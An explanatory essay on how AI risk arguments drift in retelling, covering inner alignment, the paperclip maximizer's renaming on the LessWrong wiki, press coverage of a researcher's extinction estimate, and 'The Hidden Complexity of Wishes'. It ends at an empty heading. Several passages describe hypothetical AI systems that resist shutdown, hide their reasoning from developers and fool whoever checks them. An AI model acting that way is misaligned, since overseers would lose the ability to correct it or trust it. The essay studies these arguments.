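# Correcting AI Risk Arguments That Changed in Retelling

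## What counts as a drifted argument and what counts as correcting it

AI risk arguments hold that advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm, even human extinction. Philosophers, computer scientists and bloggers developed many of them in books, papers and long posts for a small readership. Most people learn about them second-hand, from a news story, a talk or a rebuttal, and these retellings sometimes change the argument. Critics and supporters can then spend years arguing over something the original author did not say.

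To correct such retellings, volunteers write wiki pages and lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs), authors publish notes on what they meant, and some communities expect a critic to restate an argument in its strongest form before attacking it. Any of these can still get the original wrong. A wiki page can drift as far as a headline, and an author may misremember an essay from ten years ago.

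### Ideas the arguments rely on

A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best human minds in virtually every field. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent with a utility function chooses the available action whose outcome has the highest number, or the highest average number if it can't be sure what will happen. The agent's choice isn't affected by anything the rule leaves out, and many AI risk arguments depend on these omissions.

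A related concept in machine learning is the objective function, which scores a system's performance during training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) pointed out that designers can optimize a thing for some result without the thing itself optimizing for anything, a distinction that a retelling can easily lose. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would, not because the cap searches for anything.

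*Outer alignment* and *inner alignment* come from the same paper. In everyday use, outer alignment means giving an AI the right goal, and inner alignment means that the trained AI ends up with the goal it was given. The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. Training gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that pursued "reach something red" would get the same reward in every training maze as one that pursued "reach a door". The difference would show in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, where the first agent would walk to a red object instead of a door. If the developers wanted an agent that reaches doors, they specified the right objective, but the agent learned a different one.

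### Five terms and an invented example

Suppose a researcher called Ruiz publishes an essay about warehouse robots, and other people start to discuss it.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Source claim | What the original text says, as far as its wording and context settle it | Ruiz writes: "A robot that earns reward only for speed may learn to block its off switch, because a stopped robot earns nothing." |
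| Drifted version | A retelling that differs from the source claim in a way that changes what follows from it | A columnist writes: "Ruiz says robots will fight anyone who tries to switch them off." |
| Canonical restatement | A text, such as a wiki page or FAQ answer, that its writers offer as the version others should cite | A wiki page reads: "Ruiz's argument: reward for speed alone gives a robot a reason to resist shutdown." |
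| Clarification | A later statement by the original author about what the source claim meant | Ruiz writes: "By 'may' I meant that this reward makes it possible. I gave no odds." |
| Revision | A later statement that changes the claim, whether or not its author says so | Ruiz writes: "To clarify, a capable robot will block its switch whatever we reward it for." |

A retelling has drifted if it supports different conclusions from the original. A columnist who wrote "stop button" for "off switch" would misquote Ruiz without changing her argument. Omitting "only for speed" matters because a reader of the essay might think of changing the reward, while a reader of the column would see no point in trying. The wiki page is harder to judge. It keeps the condition but replaces what a robot may learn with what a robot has reason to do, and people could disagree about whether that is the same claim.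 Ruiz's revision, which opens with "To clarify", is close to what the columnist wrote, so anyone who checked only the revision would conclude that the column had reported her original argument correctly.

Researchers who check quotations in medical papers draw a similar line between harmless and serious errors. A minor error is an inaccuracy that doesn't undermine the claim, such as "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A major error is a claim that the source does not support at all. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering some 32,000 quotations and found that 16.9% contained an error and 8.0% a major one, with no improvement since such checks began in the 1980s. The total includes second-hand quotations, where the reference led to a text that itself quoted the original,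 which made up 5.3% of quotations in the 18 studies that reported them. Baethge and Jergas advise against relying on the exact figures because the underlying studies varied so much, and a rate from medicine can't be assumed to hold for AI. Still, these were mostly papers with editors, reviewers and reference lists, and news stories and social media threads have fewer checks.

Critics also have a reason to want canonical restatements. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites people worried about AI safety. A wiki page or an FAQ could fill that gap. But if the complaint is fair, whoever writes the page has to choose among several arguments, and the page will attribute the chosen one to people who may hold another.

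### Misreports, ambiguous sources and changes of mind

The complaint "That isn't what the author said" can apply in three situations, but pointing back to the original fixes only one of them.

The kind of drift that can be corrected is a misreport, where the source settles the matter and the retelling gets it wrong. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) found a clear example in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*. They traced two familiar figures, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of its freshwater withdrawals, through 3,693 documents. At least six of these cite a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but anyone who opens the report can see that it does not contain that figure.

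When the source itself is ambiguous, rereading it doesn't settle which meaning is right. The term "inner alignment" is an example. Hubinger and colleagues coined *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on its own objective. They defined the inner alignment problem as closing the gap between that objective and the one used in training. But they also described the danger more loosely, as a system whose capabilities might carry over to new situations while its objective does not. Readers came to use "inner alignment" for both ideas.

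A year later, Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, tried to settle which definition to use. His AI Alignment Forum post *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020) reserved "inner alignment" for the narrow definition and called the broad idea "objective robustness". The choice matters because a trained model that runs no internal search can have an inner alignment problem only in the broad sense. The broad wording still remained in use. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, introduced inner alignment as the question of whether a system robustly fulfils the objective its developers gave it, before giving the narrow definition. The everyday version with the maze is also broad. It would be harsh to call any of this misreporting, since the 2019 paper itself included the broad description.

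The 2020 post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, may have revised the 2019 definition, although Hubinger offered it as "my attempt at a clarification". The 2019 definition requires the gap between two objectives to close. The 2020 definition requires that a model pursuing its own objective perfectly would do nothing the training objective counts as bad. A model with a different but harmless objective therefore seems to fail the earlier test and pass the later one. At least one reader found the 2020 definitions confusing and asked for mathematical notation in a review beneath the post. The 2019 paper had included a boxed warning against reading "mesa-optimizer" as a little agent living inside the network.

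A retelling can be accurate but out of date if the author has since changed her mind. If a critic correctly describes Ruiz's old essay but attacks it after she has abandoned it, sending people back to the essay would only confirm the critic's account. A dated statement that she now thinks something else would help. Authors do not always supply one, since it is more comfortable to say they were misunderstood than to say they were wrong. Readers have to compare the later statement with the earlier text to tell whether it is a clarification or a revision, and careful readers can disagree about the result.

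### What an argument says and who holds it

Drift can change an argument's content (what it says) or its attribution (who holds it and how confidently). Puy and colleagues found both kinds in the irrigation papers. Some authors turned a share of water *withdrawn* into a share of water *consumed*, which changes the content, because much of the water that farms withdraw flows back and others can use it. Other papers kept the number but changed how confidently they stated it. In 9% of citation paths, a hedged or approximate claim became a flat fact with no new data behind it. In about 8%, a flat fact gained a hedge, so drift does not always lead to overstatement.

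Retelling can also remove information faster than it removes alarm. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 separate pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. Statements about harm survived better than reassuring ones, so the conversations became more negative as they got shorter.

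Listeners took up the tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experimenters modelled a listener's new sense of risk as

new view = old view + *s* × (negative share of the message − old view),

and estimated *s* at about 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.5 and hears a message that is 90% negative ends at 0.68, whatever became of the details. Speakers, for their part, tended to shade the message towards their own opinion, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In the experimenters' simulations a crowd that began unworried talked the risk down in the same way, which suggests that sceptics of an argument can cause drift as readily as believers. These were conversations from memory about a disinfectant, and people who retell an argument about AI can usually reopen the original. How many do is another question.

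Retelling a survey result can change its attribution, or who is said to hold which view. When AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers how likely various long-run outcomes of AI were, the median answer for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%. This means that the researcher in the middle of the range gave such outcomes a 5% chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against reading the figure as the share of researchers who expect them. Nearly half of those who answered put the chance at 10% or more. TheCPU page also notes that the question did not ask specifically about human extinction. A headline that replaced "extremely bad" with "extinction" would therefore change the content, while one that said 5% of researchers expect such outcomes would change the attribution.

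In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who by then led alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quoted him as agreeing with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

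CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* attributed the estimate to the researcher himself and kept "more than". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, gave the figure as 10% in the headline, and the article's summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition that appears in neither quoted sentence. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* summarized the post as a warning that "his company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade.

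That last version mixes a misreport with an ambiguity. Hubinger used the word "personally" to present the ten-year horizon and the odds as his own. But it is unclear from the post whether "we" meant Anthropic, its safety researchers, or the people building AI whom Coxon had just described, so a reader who took it to mean the company did not misread the post. The timeline is also unclear. Hubinger had called Coxon correct, but Coxon's "by the end of the decade" strictly means 2030 or so, while "within the next decade" runs to 2036.

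A new audience can understand even an exact quotation differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported the estimate as Hubinger's own view and observed that inside a laboratory a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. The wording has not drifted in this case, so correcting it would not help.

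### What a correction needs

For a correction to work, someone has to make it, people who hold the drifted version have to see it and believe it, and the effect has to last. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review of psychological research, concluded that corrections have trouble reaching their audience outside the laboratory because people seek out what fits their existing beliefs. Those who see a correction tend to give it little thought and are less likely to remember it. How many people a correction lastingly persuades is therefore a separate question from whether it is accurate.

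For any particular case, we therefore need to establish what the source said, what the correction changed, and who saw the correction. For Hubinger's post, checking what the source said takes a minute because the source is only a few sentences long, though one of its pronouns remains ambiguous.

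## The paperclip maximizer and its renaming on a community wiki

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and cares about nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who was one of the first to use the example, says he meant an AI that developers train for some sensible purpose but that ends up wanting something worthless. People usually explain the example as an AI that was told to make paperclips and went too far. By April 2023, editors on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, had renamed their page on the paperclip maximizer "Squiggle Maximizer" to make his meaning clear.

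### Where the goal came from in 2003

Yudkowsky probably first used the example in a March 2003 message to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed future technology. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if the hostile AIs he was discussing had any qualities besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our full human moral equipment. He did not explain in that passage how an AI might come to have such a goal.

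Bostrom (2003) used paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first used them to argue that an AI need not have human motives. A superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later he suggested how that might happen. Developers could build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team of programmers could "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and end up with one that turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Nobody in this story owns a factory at the start or orders any paperclips, and the AI builds the factories itself.

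It isn't clear who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky sent his message in March and Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in August, but academics submit papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his version before the message. Bostrom knew Yudkowsky's work, since the paper cites it twice.

### Too many paperclips, or something nobody asked for

In the popular version, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it uses up the planet because the owner never told it to stop or to spare anybody. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips*, an article about a computer game, said that the idea of an "ever-more efficient automated paperclip factory" had a history among philosophers and futurists. That was fair, because Bostrom himself used a factory in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI managing production is given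 the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Someone who tells the factory story may therefore be retelling the 2014 example accurately, not distorting the 2003 one.

On 27 October 2022, Yudkowsky contrasted his meaning of the paperclip maximizer with the popular one on Twitter. He meant the problem of "turning the future over to just any superintelligence", whose utility function might be maximized by a world that we would find almost worthless, however broad-minded we were about value. In the misunderstanding he described, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, appears in a paperclip factory instead of a research laboratory. It follows its orders mechanically and does what people intended, but too much of it. He called the lesson people draw from this version false.

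That tweet doesn't explain how an AI would get such a utility function, but Yudkowsky had described this in a December 2018 tweet. He wrote that the original idea was an alignment failure so complete that the AI's goal would look "randomly-rolled" to us. The best way to satisfy the goal, gram for gram, would happen to be a tiny molecular structure resembling a paperclip. These structures are the "squiggles" in the later name.

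Their small size follows from how a maximizer would use its materials. Suppose an AI gets one point for every object of a certain shape, whatever its size. It has a limited amount of matter, so

total score = points per gram × grams available,

and it can raise the total by making each object smaller. If an object that weighs a billionth of a gram earns the same point as one that weighs a gram, the smaller design earns a billion times as many points from the same planet. A goal that rewarded large objects would give a different result, so squiggles are one illustration of a worthless outcome and don't follow from every arbitrary goal.

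In a longer account, Yudkowsky imagined a company trying to teach its AI something like obeying human orders safely. The AI misbehaves, and the developers patch each problem they notice. It eventually learns to predict what they will reward and what they don't want to hear. The developers mistake this for good behaviour and make the AI more powerful. They catch its first six attempts to hide its thinking but miss the seventh. Its final goal grew out of something accidental, perhaps a counter that recorded its rewards during training. Yudkowsky wrote that this is what a paperclip maximizer is, and he called the factory version "a distortion of the original example".

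In each story, people choose a goal, an AI ends up with a goal, and the AI becomes powerful enough to act on it, but the stories go wrong at different steps. The factory's AI has exactly the goal its owner chose, and the owner chose badly. The company in Yudkowsky's account may have chosen well, but its AI ended up with a different goal. Rewriting the goal helps only if the AI adopts the goal people write. In the maze example from the 2019 paper on learned optimization, a better definition of "door" wouldn't have helped an agent that had learned to look for red things.

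| Possible remedy | If someone ordered the paperclips | If training produced the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the order, for instance by asking for a thousand paperclips | It could help, because the order caused the trouble | It changes nothing, because nobody ordered paperclips |
| Tell the AI to work out what people really meant | It could help, if the AI adopts that as its goal | The AI may understand what people meant and not care |
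| Reward the AI whenever it behaves well | It could help, if the rewards match what people want | The AI may behave well only while it is in training |
| Examine what the trained AI is aiming at | It would find the goal that people had already chosen | It could expose the wrong goal before the AI has any power |

Bostrom had suggested something close to the remedy in the table's second row. He wrote that people could ask a superintelligence to help determine "the real intention of our request", so that clumsy wording would do less harm. This is a good idea for the factory owner, but Yudkowsky's company would be asking a system that could already identify the intention but has a different goal. There is a separate dispute about how hard it is to specify human values.

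Objections also apply differently to each story. One critic of the factory story complained that it requires an AI too dim to see that nobody wants endless paperclips, yet clever enough to take over the world. This is a reasonable complaint about an AI that tries to follow orders and misreads them, but it doesn't apply to an AI that understands people perfectly well and has other aims. Against that possibility, the same critic argued separately that developers would have plenty of chances to notice a divergence and correct it. Yudkowsky's account of the six patched attempts and the seventh is an answer to that argument, though he gave no evidence that the scenario he described is likely.

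### How the editors changed the page

Before the renaming, the wiki page credited the example to Bostrom's 2003 paper and defined the AI as one that wanted more paperclips. The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* lists the editors without dates, but judging by the order of the entries, Raymond Arnold made the main change. He replaced the paperclips in the definition with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" and added a historical note. He wrote that many people had taken the example to be about an AI that someone instructed to manufacture paperclips, and so about outer alignment. He continued, "The originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure". In that version, people gave the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that seems completely arbitrary to humans.

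Arnold then seems to have made a smaller edit that changed the opening of this sentence to "Yudkowsky has since stated". This turned a claim about what the example originally meant into a report of what one of its originators later said about it. The page had credited Bostrom with the idea before the renaming, and afterward traced it to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003. The smaller edit instead credited Yudkowsky with first mentioning it on the Extropians list.

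Ryan Greenblatt made the last edit on 5 April 2023, so the renaming happened on or before that day. His edit changed other claims on the page. The page had said that a powerful AGI must have something close to human values if it is "not to destroy us", and he changed this to not destroying "most potential from a human perspective". He also softened the claim that human values don't emerge on their own, saying instead that they seem unlikely to.

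Three years later, in April 2026, the text of LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* still dated from Greenblatt's edit. Most of the text below the note is about paperclips. The AI improves its own intelligence because it will then make more of them, and it may turn the Earth into "paperclip manufacturing facilities", a phrase from Bostrom's paper. The page's conclusions also fit the old reading. Its editors recommend programming an AI with human values, or with the goal of working out what those values are, which would help if people had given the AI the wrong goal. But the historical note describes an AI that doesn't end up with the goal people gave it, and the conclusions contain no advice on how to prevent that. A reader who skipped the note could still believe the factory version.

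Some readers objected to the new name in the discussion attached to the page. One said that it might spread awareness of squiggles but made no sense as a renaming. This reader argued that people use "paperclip maximizer" for a different idea with different implications, which needs its own page even though both ideas started from the same example. Another reader agreed, and thought that the paperclip story was a good one for newcomers even though nobody expects it to come true literally. This reader also asked where anyone had argued that an AI would be more likely to produce molecular squiggles than paperclips or anything else. A third asked whether every AI with an inner alignment failure is supposed to be a squiggle maximizer. The answer is no, at least as the 2019 paper uses the term, because the maze agent that pursues red objects has the wrong goal, and that goal has nothing to do with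 molecules.

The complaint about the name seems right. A historical note on the old page, with a separate page for squiggles, would have corrected the record without suggesting that everyone who had written "paperclip maximizer" meant a squiggle maximizer. The difference matters in practice on LessWrong because the page also serves as a tag for posts. Under the new name it collects posts going back to 2008, including one from 2012 called "Tool for maximizing paperclips vs a paperclip maximizer". None of the listed posts has "squiggle" in its title, while five that appeared after the last edit have "paperclip" in theirs.

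Other readers objected more to the delay than to the name. One, puzzled by the October 2022 tweets, wondered why a man with a popular blog and a mission to save the world would let almost everyone misread his best-known metaphor for a decade, then correct them in a tweet that wasn't very clear. Yudkowsky had tried to correct the misreading earlier than this reader thought, in the 2018 tweet. But that was still fifteen years after the Extropians message, so his memory of what he meant is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2004.

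A commenter on the site suggested that people could have prevented such misunderstandings by explaining the idea through several different examples. A listener who misread one could have checked it against the others, and the errors would have tended to cancel out. The wiki page does contain other examples, such as an AI that turns all available matter into computers to solve a famous math problem. But most of them, like the paperclip example, start with an AI that already has a goal, so a reader couldn't learn from them whether the goal came from an order or from training.

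### Whether the 2003 texts support the correction

Neither 2003 text supports the factory reading. The wiki note is right to reject it as the original meaning, whatever Bostrom wrote in 2014.

The inner-alignment reading has little support either. Yudkowsky's message leaves the origin of the goal open. Bostrom attributes the goal to a mistake in designing the goal system, and the rest of his paper suggests that he was thinking of something closer to outer alignment. He assumes that designers will "specify" a superintelligence's motivations, recommends building it with an explicit top goal, and warns that we should be careful what we wish for "because we might get it". If programmers write the top goal directly into the system, there is no training process in which a different one could develop. Still, "a big mistake" is vague enough to include a fault that gave the AI a goal nobody had chosen,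 and a well-meaning team seems unlikely to have chosen paperclips.

A February 2004 message from Yudkowsky to another mailing list, SL4, makes the inner-alignment reading of his own early use a little less likely. A correspondent had suggested that a paperclip AI might start thinking about what paperclips are for and switch to report covers. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* that this wouldn't matter to a mind that only wanted paperclips, and that anyone who wanted something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process". Here the goal depends on what the builder decides to build. Earlier in the exchange, he had guessed that his correspondent was picturing an algorithm, such as a neural network trained by reinforcement, that doesn't cleanly separate what an AI knows from how it scores outcomes. This suggests that he was picturing an algorithm that does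 separate them, whereas his later account relies on neural networks whose preferences nobody can read. But these were passing remarks in an argument about whether distant copies of an AI could coordinate, so they can't settle what he intended a year earlier.

Both 2003 texts support the broader claim in the October 2022 tweet, that a superintelligence could be extremely capable and want something we would find worthless. Bostrom said so almost outright when he wrote that its goal could be completely arbitrary. The claim holds whether the goal came from an order, a programming mistake or training, so to that extent the tweet is a fair clarification. The inner alignment failure in the wiki note looks more like a revision, because the earlier texts gave a different cause or none. Yudkowsky may have had that cause in mind all along, and nothing in the texts rules this out. Arnold's second wording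 is defensible because Yudkowsky did later say something of the kind.

Yudkowsky can clarify his own message to the Extropians list, but he has no special authority over Bostrom's paper. The wiki used to credit that paper, which, unlike the message, explains where the goal came from.

### Retellings before and after the renaming

Before the tweets, many readers would have learned the version in Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, as it stood on 1 February 2022. The article credited Bostrom with the thought experiment, dating it to 2003, and described an advanced AI "tasked with manufacturing paperclips" that would turn everything into paperclips if nobody had programmed it to value human life. This version had no factory owner, but its AI had been given an assignment, unlike the AI in Bostrom's 2003 paper.

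LessWrong has kept more than one version online. The old wiki's uncorrected page, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, was still there in February 2026. A separate page, Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the AI by its utility function, which is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. Yudkowsky and his co-editors used the example to show that such an AI would seek matter and energy and would refuse to change its own goal, and they didn't discuss how it came to have that goal. In March 2025, Yudkowsky's page linked to the old wiki for more information. By October the link led to the squiggle page, but the definition hadn't changed.

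The correction has also changed in retelling. One writer on the site used paperclips to introduce outer alignment, and a reader replied with the wiki's historical note. The writer pointed out that the article already mentioned this and that the example still helped build intuition. But the writer had stated as fact that the original paperclip maximizer "was an inner alignment problem", omitting Arnold's qualification that this is what Yudkowsky has since stated. Some of the irrigation papers restated hedged figures as facts in the same way.

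*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, an essay which was on LessWrong in June 2026, adopts only part of the correction. The writer had learned from another post that Yudkowsky regretted his formulation, and called the common version "bastardized". The essay also explains the danger much as Yudkowsky does, saying that we don't know how to give an AI the values we want. But in its example, a person still asks for paperclips, though only ten, and the result is a massacre.

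Outside LessWrong, *Let's make paperclips!* (online in September 2026), a blog post by University of Texas at Austin computer scientist Venkat Arun, gives the outer-alignment version and shows no sign of the correction. Arun describes the thought experiment as being about "poorly specified" AI and asks readers to imagine giving an AI the single objective of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. But he summarizes the warning by saying that intelligence doesn't guarantee shared values, which is very nearly what Yudkowsky says he meant.

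Arun's own argument doesn't depend on where the goal came from, so it challenges both versions of the paperclip maximizer and can be judged without knowing that the wiki page was renamed. He suggests that a world devoted to paperclips might be surprisingly rich, with space travel, science and perhaps something like culture among the machines. He also doubts that the goal would last without a central authority to enforce it. Machines that put slightly more effort into copying themselves and slightly less into paperclips would multiply faster, until paperclip-making was a leftover habit. Bostrom had argued that a superintelligence wouldn't deliberately change its top goal, because doing so would make that goal less likely to be achieved. Arun's machines, however, lose the goal through copying errors and competition, without any of them deciding to give it up.

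## The Hidden Complexity of Wishes and a disputed clarification

In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note above his 2007 essay about a machine that grants wishes with terrible results. People had come to summarize the essay as a failed prediction that AI would not understand what we want. In the note, he denied ever having predicted this, and the old texts mostly support him. But one of his critics, Matthew Barnett, had conceded the point seven months earlier and was making a different argument, which the note doesn't settle.

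### A rescue that goes wrong

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagined an "Outcome Pump", a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If you choose heads and flip a coin, you will see heads, because time restarts whenever the coin lands on tails. You can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset, in which case

weight of an outcome = its ordinary chance × (1 − its chance of a reset).

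Suppose you flip a fair coin, with a 99% chance of a reset if it lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails. Heads gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and tails a weight of 0.5 × 0.99, so tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. To maximize something, you make a reset less likely the more of it there is.

In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly taking her away from the centre. The pump also has a regret button, which almost always resets time if you press it and was meant to rule out any outcome you would hate. But a burning beam crushes you before you can reach the button, so it never triggers a reset.

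Forbidding explosions doesn't solve the problem, because your mother might fall from a second-story window and break her neck. You want her alive, unhurt and not traumatized. You would also rather keep the family dog, though you'd accept losing it if you had to. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He expressed this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. He wrote that a finite description could cover every judgment you would make, but it wouldn't necessarily be short.

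In a 2024 reply to a reader, Yudkowsky suggested that the description might take a few tens of thousands of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He used 13,333 as a stand-in. He added that, for the purposes of the essay, getting those bits into the machine might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 answers. He had meant the essay to show how much information the machine needs, and left the difficulty of putting it there to other arguments.

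### How the essay came to look wrong

Language models changed how people read the story. The reader Yudkowsky was answering had written that the essay "has not aged well". This reader said that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow written instructions, would generally try to give people what they wanted, not a perverse literal version of it. The reader explained that such models pick up common sense by imitating human text, while the Outcome Pump has none. The essay might therefore be right about machines that don't understand language but wrong about wish-granting machines in general.

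In conversations Barnett described seeing, other people put it more bluntly. They said that Yudkowsky had made common sense sound extremely hard for an AI to learn, that it had turned out to be fairly easy, and that he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group he co-founded, should admit it.

Yudkowsky's note responds to this retelling. He said people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called that idea obviously false and said the essay argued something else. He added that the example was not literally about an AI. The essay's point was that human values are complex, which matters because it affects what people would have to get a superintelligence to want.

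Yudkowsky signed the note "EY, May 2024". The signature is the only direct evidence of the date, but other evidence fits it. In his reply to the note, Barnett said his October 2023 post was from last year, and several comments under the essay that link to that post are from October 2024. Yudkowsky therefore added the note more than sixteen years after he wrote the essay, when the dispute about language models was well under way.

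### Knowing what people want and wanting it too

The note relies on a distinction between what a system knows and what it wants. An agent with a utility function can score each action by adding up, over all possible outcomes,

P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome).

P is how likely the agent thinks the outcome is, and U is the number its utility function gives that outcome. A more intelligent agent has more accurate values of P, but nothing in the formula makes U change as P improves. If U is your mother's distance from the building, an agent could predict perfectly that you would be horrified by the explosion and cause it anyway, because your horror isn't part of U. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher David Hume's observation that facts about what is don't by themselves tell you what ought to be.

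Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, defended the distinction in the September 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering Richard Loosemore, who had argued that an AI too confused to tell human pleasure from a permanent dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand us, perhaps better than we understand ourselves, but argued that this would not guarantee that its goals matched what it understood.

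Bensinger argued that the obvious fix, programming the AI to do what we mean, may fail because programmers have to give an AI its goals at the start, when it is what he called a seed AI and may not yet be able to understand the instruction. They can't ask the finished superintelligence what code they should have begun with. If they describe a good goal slightly wrongly, the AI will keep the flawed version even after it can see the flaw.

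Chatbots have shown a small gap between what they know and what they do. In a comment on the 2007 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen said he had asked ChatGPT every week for about a year to write a poem that didn't rhyme. The poems almost always rhymed, even though ChatGPT could correctly pick out the rhyming words when he complained, and an older, weaker model managed the task. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this behavior, which another commenter attributed to ordinary incompetence.

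### What Barnett argued

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepted the distinction between knowing and wanting. He is the same Barnett who later co-wrote Mechanize's complaint that AI risk has no standard argument. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. MIRI never said that AI would fail to understand human values, and it always said that getting an AI to care about them would be an extra difficulty.
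2. MIRI also treated a separate problem as hard, that of writing down a function that says how good any outcome is.
3. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, comes close to being such a function.
4. A function about as good as an ordinary person's judgment is good enough.
5. MIRI should therefore think that alignment is somewhat easier than it used to think, even though GPT-4 may not care about anything.

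Barnett called the separate problem value identification or value specification. He said it differs from understanding because people must be able to read and use the function. An AI that merely understood our values might lie about them or say nothing. But GPT-4 will tell anyone who asks whether an outcome is good or bad, and its answers are usually reasonable. It also tends to carry out instructions as people intended them.

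Most of Barnett's evidence that MIRI thought specification was hard comes from 2016 and 2017. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, then told a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function. Barnett also quoted a paper he dated to 2016, in which Nate Soares of MIRI wrote, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." MIRI (2015) had released a first version of that paper in January 2015.

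In 2017, Soares gave a talk using the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," he said. The first difficulty he named was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares went on to say that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure that the part of the AI that picks the best-scoring option is properly connected to the result of that process. Barnett took this to mean that MIRI was worried about both.

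Barnett found the same concern in MIRI's technical agenda, whose 2017 version called writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, has a section on "Value Specification" separate from the one on designing reliable agents. A page on Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky and others explained such ideas, said that as of 2017 no formal proposal for one version of the function had survived criticism.

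These quotations show that MIRI considered specification difficult, but not that it expected people to write the function by hand. The agenda compared the task to recognizing cats in pictures, where writing the rule directly is hopeless but a system can learn it from examples. MIRI was already recommending that AI learn human values, so GPT-4 can be evidence only against the expectation that learning them would be difficult.

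The dispute is easier to follow if the questions about an AI are kept apart:

| Question | In the burning building | What GPT-4 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI know what people want? | It predicts that you would be horrified by the explosion | It often does, and neither side says MIRI expected otherwise of a superintelligence |
| Can people get a usable measure of what they want? | You have a function that scores a rescue far above an explosion | Barnett says we are close, and MIRI's defenders doubt that the answers would be reliable enough |
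| Will a powerful AI pursue that measure? | It rescues her even when it could fool whoever is checking | Very little, according to MIRI, and Barnett doesn't claim that it settles this |

Barnett's reading of "The genie knows, but doesn't care" depends on the same separation. He argued that Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the goal people gave it, but not about what they meant by it. This fairly describes the passages about the seed AI, where the trouble begins with programmers who don't fully understand what they are trying to write down.

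### The replies

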